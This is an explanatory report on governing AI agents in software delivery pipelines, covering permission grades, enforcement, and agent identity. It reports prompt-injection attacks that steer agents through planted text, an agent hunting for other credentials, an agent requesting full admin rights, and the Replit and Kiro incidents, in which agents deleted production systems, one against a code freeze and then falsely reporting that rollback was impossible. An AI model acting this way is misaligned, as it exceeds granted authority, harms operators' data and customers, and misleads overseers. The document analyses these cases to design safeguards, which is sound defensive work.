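# How much authority to give AI agents in software delivery pipelines: permissions, escalation, kill switches and replayable logs

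## Delivery pipelines, AI agents and the question of authority

A delivery pipeline is the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases software. Programmers also call it CI/CD, short for continuous integration (merging and testing everyone's changes often) and continuous delivery or deployment (getting the tested result to users). It is a standard part of DevOps, which joins the work of writing software to the work of running it. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, 83.4% of respondents who use DevOps practices ran these pipelines.

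Companies now let AI agents work in these pipelines. An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and acts on other systems through tools. It may review code changes, sort bug reports, diagnose a failed build or write the fix. Each use gives the agent some operational authority, which is the set of actions it can take on real systems without anyone else acting. An agent needs enough authority to be useful, but too much can let it delete a database before anyone checks. A team therefore has to decide how much authority to give each agent, how to stop it, and how to account for its actions afterwards.

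### One change on its way to production

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants the payment service to wait ten seconds for the bank's reply instead of five. She edits one line and records the edit in the team's shared repository as a commit, a snapshot of the files with her name and the date. Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commit into the main version. This starts the pipeline. A server reads a workflow file, usually written in YAML and stored in the repository with the code. According to *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026), such files define triggers (when to start), jobs and steps (what to run), environments (where to run it) and conditions (what must hold before the next part begins).

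The build first turns the source code into a package that a server can run. Tests then exercise the package; one might simulate a bank that takes eight seconds to reply and check that the payment still goes through. A colleague reads the change and approves it, and the developer merges it. The pipeline installs the package in staging, a copy of the live environment without real customers, and then in production, where customers pay with real money. If payments begin to fail, somebody orders a rollback and the pipeline restores the previous version, but this does not refund customers whom the faulty version charged twice.

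JetBrains' *AI in DevOps* (2026) treats the delivery pipeline as a way to produce evidence. The build confirms that the code compiles, the tests confirm how it behaves, and the deployment process confirms that a release can be deployed and rolled back cleanly. People then use this evidence to decide whether to ship, so they need signals they can reproduce. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes on one run and fails on the next with the same code. A team with many flaky tests soon learns to rerun them until they pass.

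A policy gate is a point where the pipeline stops unless a stated condition is met. The most common gate blocks merges into the main version of the code until the tests pass and a reviewer approves. GitHub, the largest code host, calls this feature "branch protection".

### What an agent is, and where it can enter

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives a task and produces a tool call, which is a request to another system, such as a shell command or an API request. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next call. The loop continues until the model indicates that the task is finished. The model only produces text, but that text has effects because the surrounding software sends each call with a credential. The credential is a password, key or token that identifies the caller and so determines what the other system will permit.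 A pipeline step that runs an agent often holds two credentials. One is a key to the model provider's service, which the step uses to call the model. The other is a token for the repository, which determines whether the agent can only read the code or also change it.

An agent given the task "find out why last night's build failed, and fix it" has no prewritten sequence of steps to follow. It might fetch the log, find that a library version has disappeared from the public registry, change the version number in the file that lists the libraries, run the tests and open a pull request.

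Agents can be used at every stage. Microsoft's *DevOps Playbook for the Agentic Era* (2026), a strategy paper from a company that sells coding agents, distinguishes the editor, the pull request, the pipeline and production. These stages apply to the developer's payment change roughly as follows.

| Stage | What an agent can do | What normally checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Write code, propose restructuring, draft tests | The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion |
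| Pull request | Open one, answer reviewers' comments, revise | Branch protection and a required human approval |
| Build and tests | Start builds, diagnose failures, repair them within a set scope | Checks on the scope of the repair and the origin of its components |
| Approval and staging | Assist with the release | A person approves the deployment |
| Production and rollback | Detect anomalies, propose fixes, run repairs approved in advance | Written procedures; a person decides on rollback |

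Products already exist for the last row. In the podcast episode *The Rise of Autonomous Ops*, David Yanacek of Amazon Web Services presented the company's DevOps Agent, which diagnoses incidents and suggests fixes.

Two of these positions can weaken the checks themselves. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, a passing test is weaker evidence that the code works, and Microsoft advises teams to mark such tests as potentially biased. An agent can also edit the workflow file, which defines the checks its own work must pass. A single edit is enough to disable a check, although Ghaleb found edits to pipeline configuration by agents uncommon, according to the literature review in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026).

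Gates matter more for agents than for employees, as John Willis, an IT operations veteran and co-author of *The DevOps Handbook*, told a conference of technology leaders in *AI for Managers* (2025). He described a bank employee who finds a directory protected, realises that an important funds service depends on it, and looks for another way, because forcing access would get them fired at best and jailed at worst. Agents get long specifications of what to build but hardly ever a matching statement of what company policy forbids, and a gate works even when the agent doesn't know why it is there.

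### Scripted steps and chosen steps

A scripted step is designed to be deterministic, so the same code, tools and environment should give the same result. Anyone who reads the workflow file knows in advance which commands will run. An agent's step is non-deterministic because the model samples its output from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The same task can therefore produce a different tool call on another run, and since every result affects the next choice, a small early difference can grow into a different course of action. For example, an agent could make a build pass by replacing a missing library with an older version, removing the feature that needs the library, or deleting the test that fails. It might choose a different fix on another run, even when given the identical log.

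The contrast between scripts and agents can be overstated, because scripts also fail unpredictably, such as when a network drops or a supplier updates a component. But a script's behavior varies mostly in whether a known command succeeds, while an agent can also vary in which command it runs.

A reviewer therefore learns less from reading the workflow file than before. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, a team describes a task in ordinary prose, and a compiler turns the description into a workflow file. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) show in *GHAgentCI* that these workflows can declare the agent's tools, permitted outputs and network policy. The team can set these limits in advance, but which calls the agent will make within them remains open.

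Ogenrwot and colleagues also provide the best current measure of how widespread this is. They searched the workflow histories of about 197,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found that 6,345 of them, about 3%, had at some time declared a coding agent in a workflow; 4,598 still did. Most of the current workflows appear to be for review (38%) or for sorting incoming issues (34%), and under 6% for writing code. The researchers counted declarations in files and did not observe the agents running. Company surveys show a similar pattern. In the JetBrains survey that Help Net Security reported, 48.8% of organisations used AI for at least one task connected with their pipelines, but only 8% ran AI-powered steps inside a build or test.

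Outside the pipeline, by contrast, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). The agents' output still enters the pipeline. In *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) counted 61,837 workflow runs triggered by 3,067 pull requests from agents, about twenty runs per pull request.

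The GHAgentCI figures also show that where an issue or comment can start the agent, 85% of workflows restrict who may do so, but only 19% state explicitly what the agent's token permits. The rest use whatever default the repository or its owner has set. Most of these teams seem to have thought more about who can start the agent than about what it can do.

### Willis's case for starting from authority

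Willis argued in 2026 that this is backwards. He made the argument in *DevOps meets AI agents*, a Pop Goes the Stack podcast interview with Lori MacVittie and Joel Moses of F5, an application delivery and security company. It has five steps, some stronger than others.

Willis begins by describing how DevOps teams treated their pipelines as deterministic. They ran tests and security scans, kept the results, and showed them to auditors as evidence that forbidden things could not happen. He concedes that this was "sort of a falsehood anyway". That weakens his argument only slightly, because it requires only that the assumption was close enough to the truth for audits to rely on it. But the break with the past is less clean than it sounds, because companies with flaky tests and occasional outages were already accepting risk without writing down how much.

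Language models, he says, err at some rate, and he gives 99 correct answers in a hundred as an illustration, not a measurement. Even that error rate would be a concern for anyone who runs agents, because errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent takes twenty steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of a run without any error is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Real steps are not independent, and an agent may notice and repair a mistake, so the true figure could be better or worse. An agent's error may also change a production system, whereas a chatbot's error is a wrong answer.

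From this Willis concludes that an organisation must say what rate of error it accepts. Auditors used to ask for proof that something could never happen. Now the question is whether a rate below, say, 5% is tolerable, and a company that can tolerate no errors cannot use these tools. MacVittie compared accepting this risk to letting her son drive in Wisconsin, where every driver eventually hits a deer. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) draw the same lesson from the work of safety-assurance researchers, who increasingly recognise that nobody can certify a system with sampled outputs in yes-or-no terms. Their interviews with eighteen senior practitioners also show that a single percentage would settle little. One interviewee designs driver-assistance systems to a target of one failure in a hundred million hours. A single percentage also counts a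 wrong label on a bug report the same as a wrongly deleted table.

So how much harm an error causes depends on what the agent can do, which is why Willis wants companies to ask first whether an agent only retrieves information ("reads"), changes things ("mutates") or runs code ("executes"). In large organisations he keeps hearing a different question, whether agents should connect through a command line or through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. JetBrains' *Introducing TeamCity 2026.1* announces both for the same build server. A token that permits deleting a project permits it through either one. The choice still matters, because an agent with an open command line can combine any programs it finds there, while an MCP server offers a fixed list of tools. But that is a difference in what the agent can do, which Willis's question already covers.

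Authority should then grow with experience. At first a person approves every action. Later the person only watches and intervenes when needed, and the agent moves up a grade once its results have been consistent. Willis cites the automatic repair software of the last decade as a precedent, which operators distrusted at first and then gradually allowed to act. Moses compares the decision to choosing how many rights to give an intern.

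This is probably the weakest step. Bosch and colleagues reject the idea that every organisation moves up through the same levels of agent authority. In their model, an agent's authority should fit the assurance and oversight around it, and more authority is not better in itself, so a company might sensibly limit an agent to reading permanently. They offer this as a hypothesis for testing. A month of accurate diagnoses is also weak evidence of how well the same agent would make repairs, and part of that record no longer applies when the supplier replaces the model.

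Willis also draws on W. Edwards Deming (1900–1993), the American statistician who taught Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War to improve quality by studying the variation in a process. Willis has written a book about Deming and holds that DevOps reinvented Toyota's methods, and that Toyota had reinvented Deming's. This makes Deming a natural authority for him to use now that delivery pipelines have begun to vary.

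Willis says little about the controls themselves in the Pop Goes the Stack interview. He names containment, escalation policies, kill switches, logging, replay and explainability, and mentions two technologies that might provide containment. He does not say which actions an agent must refer to a person, what a kill switch should cut off, or what a log must contain to be replayable. Asked for practical advice, he recommends a cup of coffee and a pause, and calls the idea of a 90-day plan ridiculous. This is reasonable for a conversation of about twenty minutes, but companies will need more detail to meet the demands he forecast in his 2025 talk. He said auditors will ask how a company got a given answer and will not accept the explanation that the AI did it.

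## Reading, changing and executing: three grades of permission

Willis sorts agents by whether they read, mutate or execute, but he does not define these words in the Pop Goes the Stack interview. Their everyday meanings put some common actions in the wrong grade. Running the tests, for example, executes whatever the test files contain, though it sounds like reading the code. It is safer to define the grades by what an action can do to the state of a system, meaning its files, data, configuration and running processes.

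A read-only permission lets the agent retrieve information without changing the target system. A mutating permission lets it make a specified change, such as adding a label to a bug report or setting a timeout to ten seconds, and anyone who reads the request can tell what will change. An executing permission lets the agent run code or start a process. No one can tell the effects from the request alone, because they depend on the code. The only firm limit on them is what the runner, the machine that carries out a pipeline job, can reach with its credentials and network connections.

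A read leaves the target's state unchanged. A mutation makes the change named in the request, so a reviewer can judge it by looking at that change. An execution can leave the target in any state that some program could produce from the current one with the runner's credentials and connections. To judge an execution, the reviewer has to read the code or restrict those credentials and connections.

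Vendors divide permissions differently. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the help page for a test feature of its development platform, sorts tools into read, write and delete. Separating deletion is sensible because some deletions cannot be undone, but the scheme has no category for running code, which involves the hardest decisions.

### Why the grades do not form a ladder

For a single system and a single set of credentials, the three grades are ordered, so an agent could start with reading and later earn changing and executing. If a program can use an administrator's token for the production database, it can do everything a read tool or a write tool with the same token could do, so *R(s, c)* includes both *s* and every *m(s)* that the token permits.

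The three grades do not rank risk consistently across systems. An agent that can run any code in a disposable container, with no network and no credentials, can damage only the container. An agent that cannot run code, but whose one mutating tool deletes customer records, can do far more damage. Reading can also be worse than changing. Most companies would rather have an agent misspell a heading in the documentation than copy the customer table.

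So the grade alone cannot determine which actions need a person's approval. Microsoft requires approval for any action that changes state, but after a year of running agents in production it concluded that restriction alone was not enough. If every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. A blanket rule for changes would also require the same approval process for correcting the heading as for deleting the customer.

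### Hard cases

An agent that reads a build log to find out why a build failed may come across a database password that somebody left there. This is still a read, because the log stays the same, but the agent now has a credential that nobody meant to give it, and the password has gone to the model provider with the rest of the text. Agents may also search for credentials. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens without asking anyone. Every step of that search was a read. A team therefore has to keep secrets out of its logs before giving an agent read access to them.

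Running a test suite is execution. Tests are programs that run with the runner's credentials, and the agent may have just edited them. If a settings file points them at the live database instead of a practice copy, a routine clean-up step can empty the customers' tables. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode can list files and show pending changes without asking, but it needs the user's approval to run tests.

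Previewing an infrastructure change is harder to grade. Tools such as Terraform use files that describe a company's servers, networks and databases. Before applying an edit, an engineer can have the tool compare the files with what exists and print the changes it would make. This preview builds nothing, but it can run code. Terraform loads plug-ins to produce it, and the files can name an external program for Terraform to run, so an agent that can edit the files can use the preview to run code. A preview counts as read-only if people have reviewed the files and its token can only read, but a preview of the agent's own unreviewed files counts as execution.

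A clean preview is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the conference talk *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, Bell (2026) points out that dry runs do not catch everything, and that the hard part is often whether a role has the right permissions, the network connects, or something already in place conflicts with the change. In production, the blogger 3h4x (2026) always has a person, never an agent, apply infrastructure changes, delete running services and migrate databases.

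Opening a pull request is a small change, because it creates a record and doesn't affect anything customers use. But it can also start the pipeline, which executes the agent's code with credentials that may be broader than the agent's own. In that case, permission to open a pull request is also permission to execute code, and the team limits that permission by deciding what the pipeline can access while the change is still unapproved.

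Editing a workflow file is the same file operation as editing a help page, but its effects come when the pipeline runs what the file specifies. One new line can run a program or give a job a token it did not have. So the edit is a change when the agent makes it and leads to an execution later, possibly under someone else's name.

A rule that permits any Python command permits nearly everything the user's account can do, because Python can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore drops blanket rules for Python, Node and Ruby when it enters "auto mode", in which a second model reviews risky commands in place of the user. It also drops rules for the "run" commands of package managers, which execute whatever script the project has stored under a given name. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

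### The argument that read-only access is safe

Many products let agents read freely. By default GitLab runs read tools without asking and prompts the user for the rest, and Anthropic exempts file reads and searches from the second model's review. The reasoning behind such defaults is rarely written out, but it seems to be this:

1. A read leaves the target system unchanged.
2. An action that leaves the target system unchanged does no harm.
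3. Therefore an agent that can only read does no harm.

Reading by definition leaves a system unchanged, though tools do not always meet that definition. A heavy query, for example, can slow a production database until customers notice. Reading can also do harm without changing the system. If a thief copies a company's customer list, the company is harmed even though it still has the list. What an agent reads can also change what it does next, which may harm a different system from the one it read.

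The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain the mechanism with what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions they find in text and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. An agent with all three capabilities may therefore read a planted instruction, fetch the private data and send it away. In one demonstration, researchers planted an instruction in a calendar event's description. The agent read it through a calendar tool and also had a tool that could run code on the user's computer.

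Pipelines contain a lot of text that outsiders can write, including bug reports, comments and the documentation of downloaded libraries. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), a paper on agents in delivery pipelines, warns that even a crafted log message or error output could steer an agent that repairs builds.

The argument for read-only access is much stronger when an agent's read tools give it no way to send anything out, because the third capability is then missing. But fetching a web page is usually classed as a read, and the address of the page can carry a password to whoever runs the server. A team therefore has to look at everything the agent can use in a session. The Model Context Protocol maintainers write that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. They quote a workable rule from a reader of Willison's newsletter: once a session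 has taken in untrusted content, any action that could send data out is blocked or needs a person's approval.

Read-only access is still useful. It rules out deletion, the accident many teams fear most, and lets a company try an agent on real failures without giving it control of the live service. But the company should also check where the data can go.

### Data plane and control plane

The grades do not capture how greatly two mutations of the same size can differ in importance, as the workflow file showed. To make this distinction, Barnes and colleagues borrow two terms from computer networking, where the data plane carries traffic and the control plane decides its routes. In a delivery pipeline, data-plane authority covers local work inside one run, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers changes to the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies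 and approval gates. A bad edit to a gate matters more than a bad patch because it affects every change that later passes through the gate, rather than just one.

The two distinctions are independent, so a permission has a place on both:

| | Data plane | Control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read a build log | Read the list of required approvals |
| Mutate | Push a fix to a branch | Reduce the required approvals from two to one |
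| Execute | Rerun the tests | Run a script that rewrites the deployment rules |

Some cases near the boundary are hard to classify. Releasing a new version to production belongs to the data plane because it leaves the rules alone, even though it changes the live service for every customer. A test file is ordinary code, but an agent that deletes an inconvenient check from it weakens the gate that depends on the test. Configuration can also be mistaken for code. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* describes a setting that determines which outside addresses an agent may contact. The setting is in a repository file, where branch protection and merge approval stop the agent from widening its own access with a routine-looking edit.

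Barnes and colleagues then examined how much of each kind of authority agents have in existing systems. They looked at research prototypes that repair failing builds, such as Repairnator and RepairAgent, and at the public documentation of commercial products from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon, Google, Datadog and others. The agents worked on the data plane and sent their changes to people as pull requests. None of the systems could change deployment policies, approval gates, rollback thresholds or workflow definitions without human approval.

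This is useful evidence of how vendors design products, but weaker evidence of how companies use them. The paper draws on selected examples, does not claim to be a systematic review, and acknowledges that vendors' documents may be incomplete or coloured by marketing. It states in places that no publicly documented system delegates this authority, but a selection of examples cannot establish that. Documentation also cannot show how a customer has set up the product. A company that gives an agent an administrator's token has delegated control-plane authority, even if the manual recommends otherwise.

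Agents do propose control-plane changes. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* covers about 33,600 pull requests by agents, of which 2,383 changed pipeline files. Projects merged 67.8% of those, against 71.8% of the rest, and workflow runs succeeded roughly 75% of the time in both groups. The study concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code, but I would not rely on that conclusion for changes to gates.

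GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) also warns that agents can modify pipeline configuration, sometimes without a person reviewing each step. It recommends merge approval rules that apply regardless of who opened the request. These rules protect the configuration only if the approver notices the workflow file among the other edits, so it is safer to require a separate, named approver for those files.

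### What enforces a permission

A permission limits an agent only if some software blocks the actions outside it. That software can run in the target system, in the program that runs the agent, or between the two.

In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and roles to accounts, and the target system checks the role on every request. Tokens often work in a similar way. The setup guide for a GitLab agent from CNOE, an open-source group that builds platform tools, distinguishes a full-access token from a read-only one, which blocks deletion through any tool. Enforcing permissions in the target system is the strongest of the common controls, but it fails if the agent inherits a developer's credentials or somebody picks too broad a role. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which an employee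 asked Claude for read-only billing access, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A check blocked the attempt.

A tool allowlist names the tools an agent can call, and the program that runs the agent enforces it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first checks the rules that deny a call, then those that ask the user, then those that allow it, and applies the first rule that matches. If a rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's view. If a rule denies only a pattern, such as commands that begin with the delete command `rm`, the agent can still use the shell for commands that don't match, and Python can delete a file without `rm`. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code that the agent can reach a file through the built-in file tools or through the shell, and that a control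 on one path does not automatically cover the other.

Rules based on names have the same weakness. CNOE's guide blocks GitLab tools whose names start with "delete" or "remove", but it also warns teams to always block a general query tool, because requests through it bypass the name rules. Allowlists work better when each tool does one thing. 3h4x gives an agent one tool that queries the monitoring system and another that searches logs, each with a fixed address and defined parameters, so the agent has less need of a shell when it investigates a failure.

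An allowlist also has no effect where the program does not apply it. GitLab lets administrators set each tool to run, ask first or stay blocked. An earlier version of the help page listed automated flows as covered by these settings, but the July 2026 version lists as a known issue that the settings have no effect on flows in pipeline runners. The reason is that in a pipeline, according to GitLab's *Configure flow execution*, the runner carries out the file operations and Git commands that the model requests, so the runner's own permissions set the limit. An administrator who blocked deletion and then moved the agent into the pipeline would lose that protection without changing a setting.

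A policy engine is a separate program that checks a proposed action against written rules and returns a decision. It can consider the tool's name, its arguments, the environment and whether an approved ticket exists. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes a team that uses a reviewer agent to judge whether proposed actions are safe, but writes its safety constraints as policy code rather than leaving them to the reviewer's prompt. Red Hat combines policy engines in Kubernetes, the system that runs its containers, with a gateway that authorises individual tools. Databricks' *Control a coding agent's GitHub MCP access* shows a simple version, a single gateway setting that blocks every GitHub tool that creates, modifies or deletes data. A policy engine can refuse only actions that pass through it, so an agent with a shell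 and a GitHub token can bypass the gateway. A sandbox limits what a program can touch while it runs.

Labels on tools do not restrict what the tools can do. In the Model Context Protocol, a server can attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool, which describe whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may make destructive changes. But the server's developer writes the labels, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. During the design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. As a compromise, the protocol calls every annotation a hint. A company can reasonably feed hints from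 its own servers into a policy engine, but it should treat the labels on a stranger's tools as unverified claims.

### What users allow

These controls are only as narrow as the rules people write for them. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written at least one rule that allowed shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command.

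It is unclear whether the last two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with rules. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allowed almost anything. If they refer only to users with rules, about 24% of all active users wrote such a rule. Either way, a large minority had granted broad permission to execute through a rule that named a single program. Also, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

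The figures come from a company arguing that its automatic reviewer should replace those prompts, and they describe people at their own terminals. Someone who lets an agent run Python on a laptop may be more careful with a release server. But settings files are easy to copy, and a rule that was tolerable on a laptop gives an agent much more access on a runner with a deployment token.

### The Replit deletion

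In July 2025 an agent from the online programming platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies. Lemkin had been testing the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in production should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* reproduces his post saying that the rollback had worked.

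Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and from text the agent produced. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is not evidence of what went wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of the cause. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should never have been possible.

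The freeze was an instruction. It may have made a deletion less likely, but the agent could still access the database and run the delete command. Anthropic says of its own product that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. A freeze enforced through permissions would have removed write access until a person restored it.

Masad's remedies support the same conclusion. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. An agent working in development cannot delete production data it has no connection to, however badly it misreads an instruction. Replit also announced a planning mode to let users discuss changes without putting live code at risk. Such a mode is a boundary only if the software withholds the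 tools that make changes, rather than just instructing the agent to plan.

### A permission table for one deployment agent

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to release its payment service, watch for errors and restore the previous version if necessary. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a training lesson, works through a similar case for an insurer's customer portal. The agent gets one tool that releases a stated version, one that waits until five minutes after the release and returns the server error rate, and one that rolls back. The rollback tool takes no input, so the agent cannot choose which version to restore.

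Each environment has its own tool server and its own token, and the staging job holds only the staging token. Separate servers matter because Claude Code's allow-rules specify a server and a tool but not the tool's arguments. If both environments shared a server, a rule that allowed releases to staging would also allow releases to production.

The table below keeps the lesson's arrangement for status, release and rollback. The other rows apply the grades and hard cases above.

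| Action | Grade and plane | Staging | Production | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read release status and error rates | Read, data | Allowed | Allowed | Token for that environment |
| Search logs | Read, data | Allowed | Allowed, with secrets removed | Narrow log tool; no open network access |
| Release a version | Execute, data | Allowed after an approved merge | Denied until the release manager approves a ticket | Separate servers; a check before each call |
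| Roll back | Execute, data | Allowed | Allowed, as a procedure approved in advance | Tool with no choice of version |
| Change the database structure | Mutate, data | An engineer approves | A person does it | Database role without that right in production |
| Run any shell or Python command | Execute, either plane | Denied | Denied | Tool absent from the agent's list |
| Edit workflow files or approval rules | Mutate, control | Denied | Denied | Repository role; branch protection |
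| Change its own permissions | Mutate, control | Denied | Denied | Settings that only an administrator can edit |

A release counts as execution even though the request contains only a version number, because the new package then runs with the payment service's credentials. In production, the release tool is not on the allowlist, but a small program that runs before each call can allow a release if the release manager has authorised it. If that program fails to run, the release does not happen, which engineers call failing closed.

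The production rollback is the most debatable entry. The agent can change what every customer uses without asking anyone, and the old version may not work with a database that has changed since. The argument for allowing it is that customers suffer while the team looks for someone to approve the rollback, and that the previous version has already run in production. Anthropic makes rollback the most rehearsed path in the pipeline and has teams practice it regularly in staging. A team that has not done this should require approval for the rollback too.

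The ban on editing workflow files protects the restrictions in the other rows. The workflow file determines which token each job receives, so an agent that could edit it and get the edit merged could give the staging job the production token.

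## Whose authority the agent uses: identity and delegation

The online shop's deployment agent has its own token for each environment. A developer who starts a coding agent in her terminal usually doesn't create a token for it, because the agent can use the logins she already has there. A team can lend the agent a person's credentials, give it its own machine identity, or tie its identity to whoever makes the request. The choice affects what the agent can reach and whose name appears on its work.

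### Borrowed credentials

An agent that borrows a developer's credentials can do anything she can do with them. The database checks her token and applies her role, so if she can delete the customer table, the agent can too. The log records only her name, so if the table is deleted, it doesn't show whether she or the agent issued the command.

When an agent borrows the authority of the person using it, nobody gains access by asking it for help. But employees often hold far more authority than any one task needs, and they rely on judgement not to use it. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish what a system can technically do from what it has a right to do. Professional norms and accountability keep people within what they have a right to do. Software needs explicit controls, because without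 them it is limited only by what it can technically do.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their AWS spending, was interrupted in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

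Amazon replied that user error, not AI, was the cause: a role had been misconfigured. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper describes what the agent did with its access and Amazon explains why it had that access. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. If Kiro did borrow the engineer's permissions, the outage may have required both an overly broad role and a bad choice by the agent.

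The Financial Times linked a second outage to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it also said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, which suggests that something happened. The length of the December event is also unsettled. Amazon called it brief in a statement to Reuters, carried by The Standard, but its public reply gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours.

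Amazon's causal argument is weaker than its account of the permissions. It said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. A role that broad would have let an engineer delete the environment by hand, but that does not show that an engineer would have been as likely to do so. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells Kiro. Amazon responded similarly to separate incidents in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon said only one involved AI and that AI was not the cause, although internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor.

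Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review helps whether a bad idea comes from an engineer or an agent, but it does not separate the agent's permissions from the engineer's. In December 2026, AWS previewed identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

### Machine identities and the confused deputy

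A service account is an account that software signs in to, not a person. A team can give an agent's service account a narrow role, and the agent's actions are then recorded under its own name. But the role stays the same whoever asks. If the shop's agent can deploy to production, a trainee who lacks that permission can ask the agent to deploy, and the records may show only the agent's name.

Sharing one account among several agents makes this worse. GitLab warns that the same account may then appear to have both written and reviewed a change. In its design document *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, GitLab considered accounts that would work across its whole service, but compromising one could have affected every user of GitLab.com. It instead chose a separate account for each customer group and each automated task.

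The trainee's trick is a simple case of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's users could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, including to the billing file stored there. A user then named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

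The compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy rejects adding a check for forbidden file names, because the directory held other sensitive files and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

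Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the output file, and he had none for the billing file. Hardy's employer had its own capability-based system, and he admits to changing some details of the story, but the argument does not depend on those details.

In a delivery pipeline, the deputy could be an agent that sorts bug reports using a service account that can read every repository. An outsider files a report that asks it to include the payment service's settings file "for reference", and the agent posts the file in a public reply. The agent has used its own authority to give the outsider a file he could not open himself. Users could misdirect Tymshare's compiler only through a file name, but any text an agent reads may work as an instruction.

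### Composite identity

GitLab gives the agent a token that belongs to the agent's service account but also contains the ID of the person who made the request. GitLab (2025) first offered this composite identity to customers through its integration with Amazon Q. According to GitLab's current help page, *Composite identity*, the agent gets the more restrictive of the person's and the service account's roles. A trainee who cannot deploy therefore gets an agent that cannot deploy. The service account has the Developer role, so even a Maintainer, who has wider rights, gets an agent with a Developer's rights. The agent can reach only projects that both the person and the service account can reach.

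When an agent pushes a commit directly, GitLab lists the service account as the author and the developer who prompted the agent as the committer, according to its programmers' guide *Composite Identity*. The developer is still the author of the merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. By default, GitLab prevents people from approving their own merge requests. If the agent were the merge request's author, the developer could approve the result without a colleague's review.

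This protection doesn't cover scheduled automations. They have no requester, so they run on a service account and are limited only by its role. Composite identity also doesn't fully solve the problem of the bug report. If the agent runs in the outsider's name, it cannot open the settings file. But if a maintainer asks it to deal with the report, it has her access, up to the limits of the Developer role, and the outsider's text can still misdirect it.

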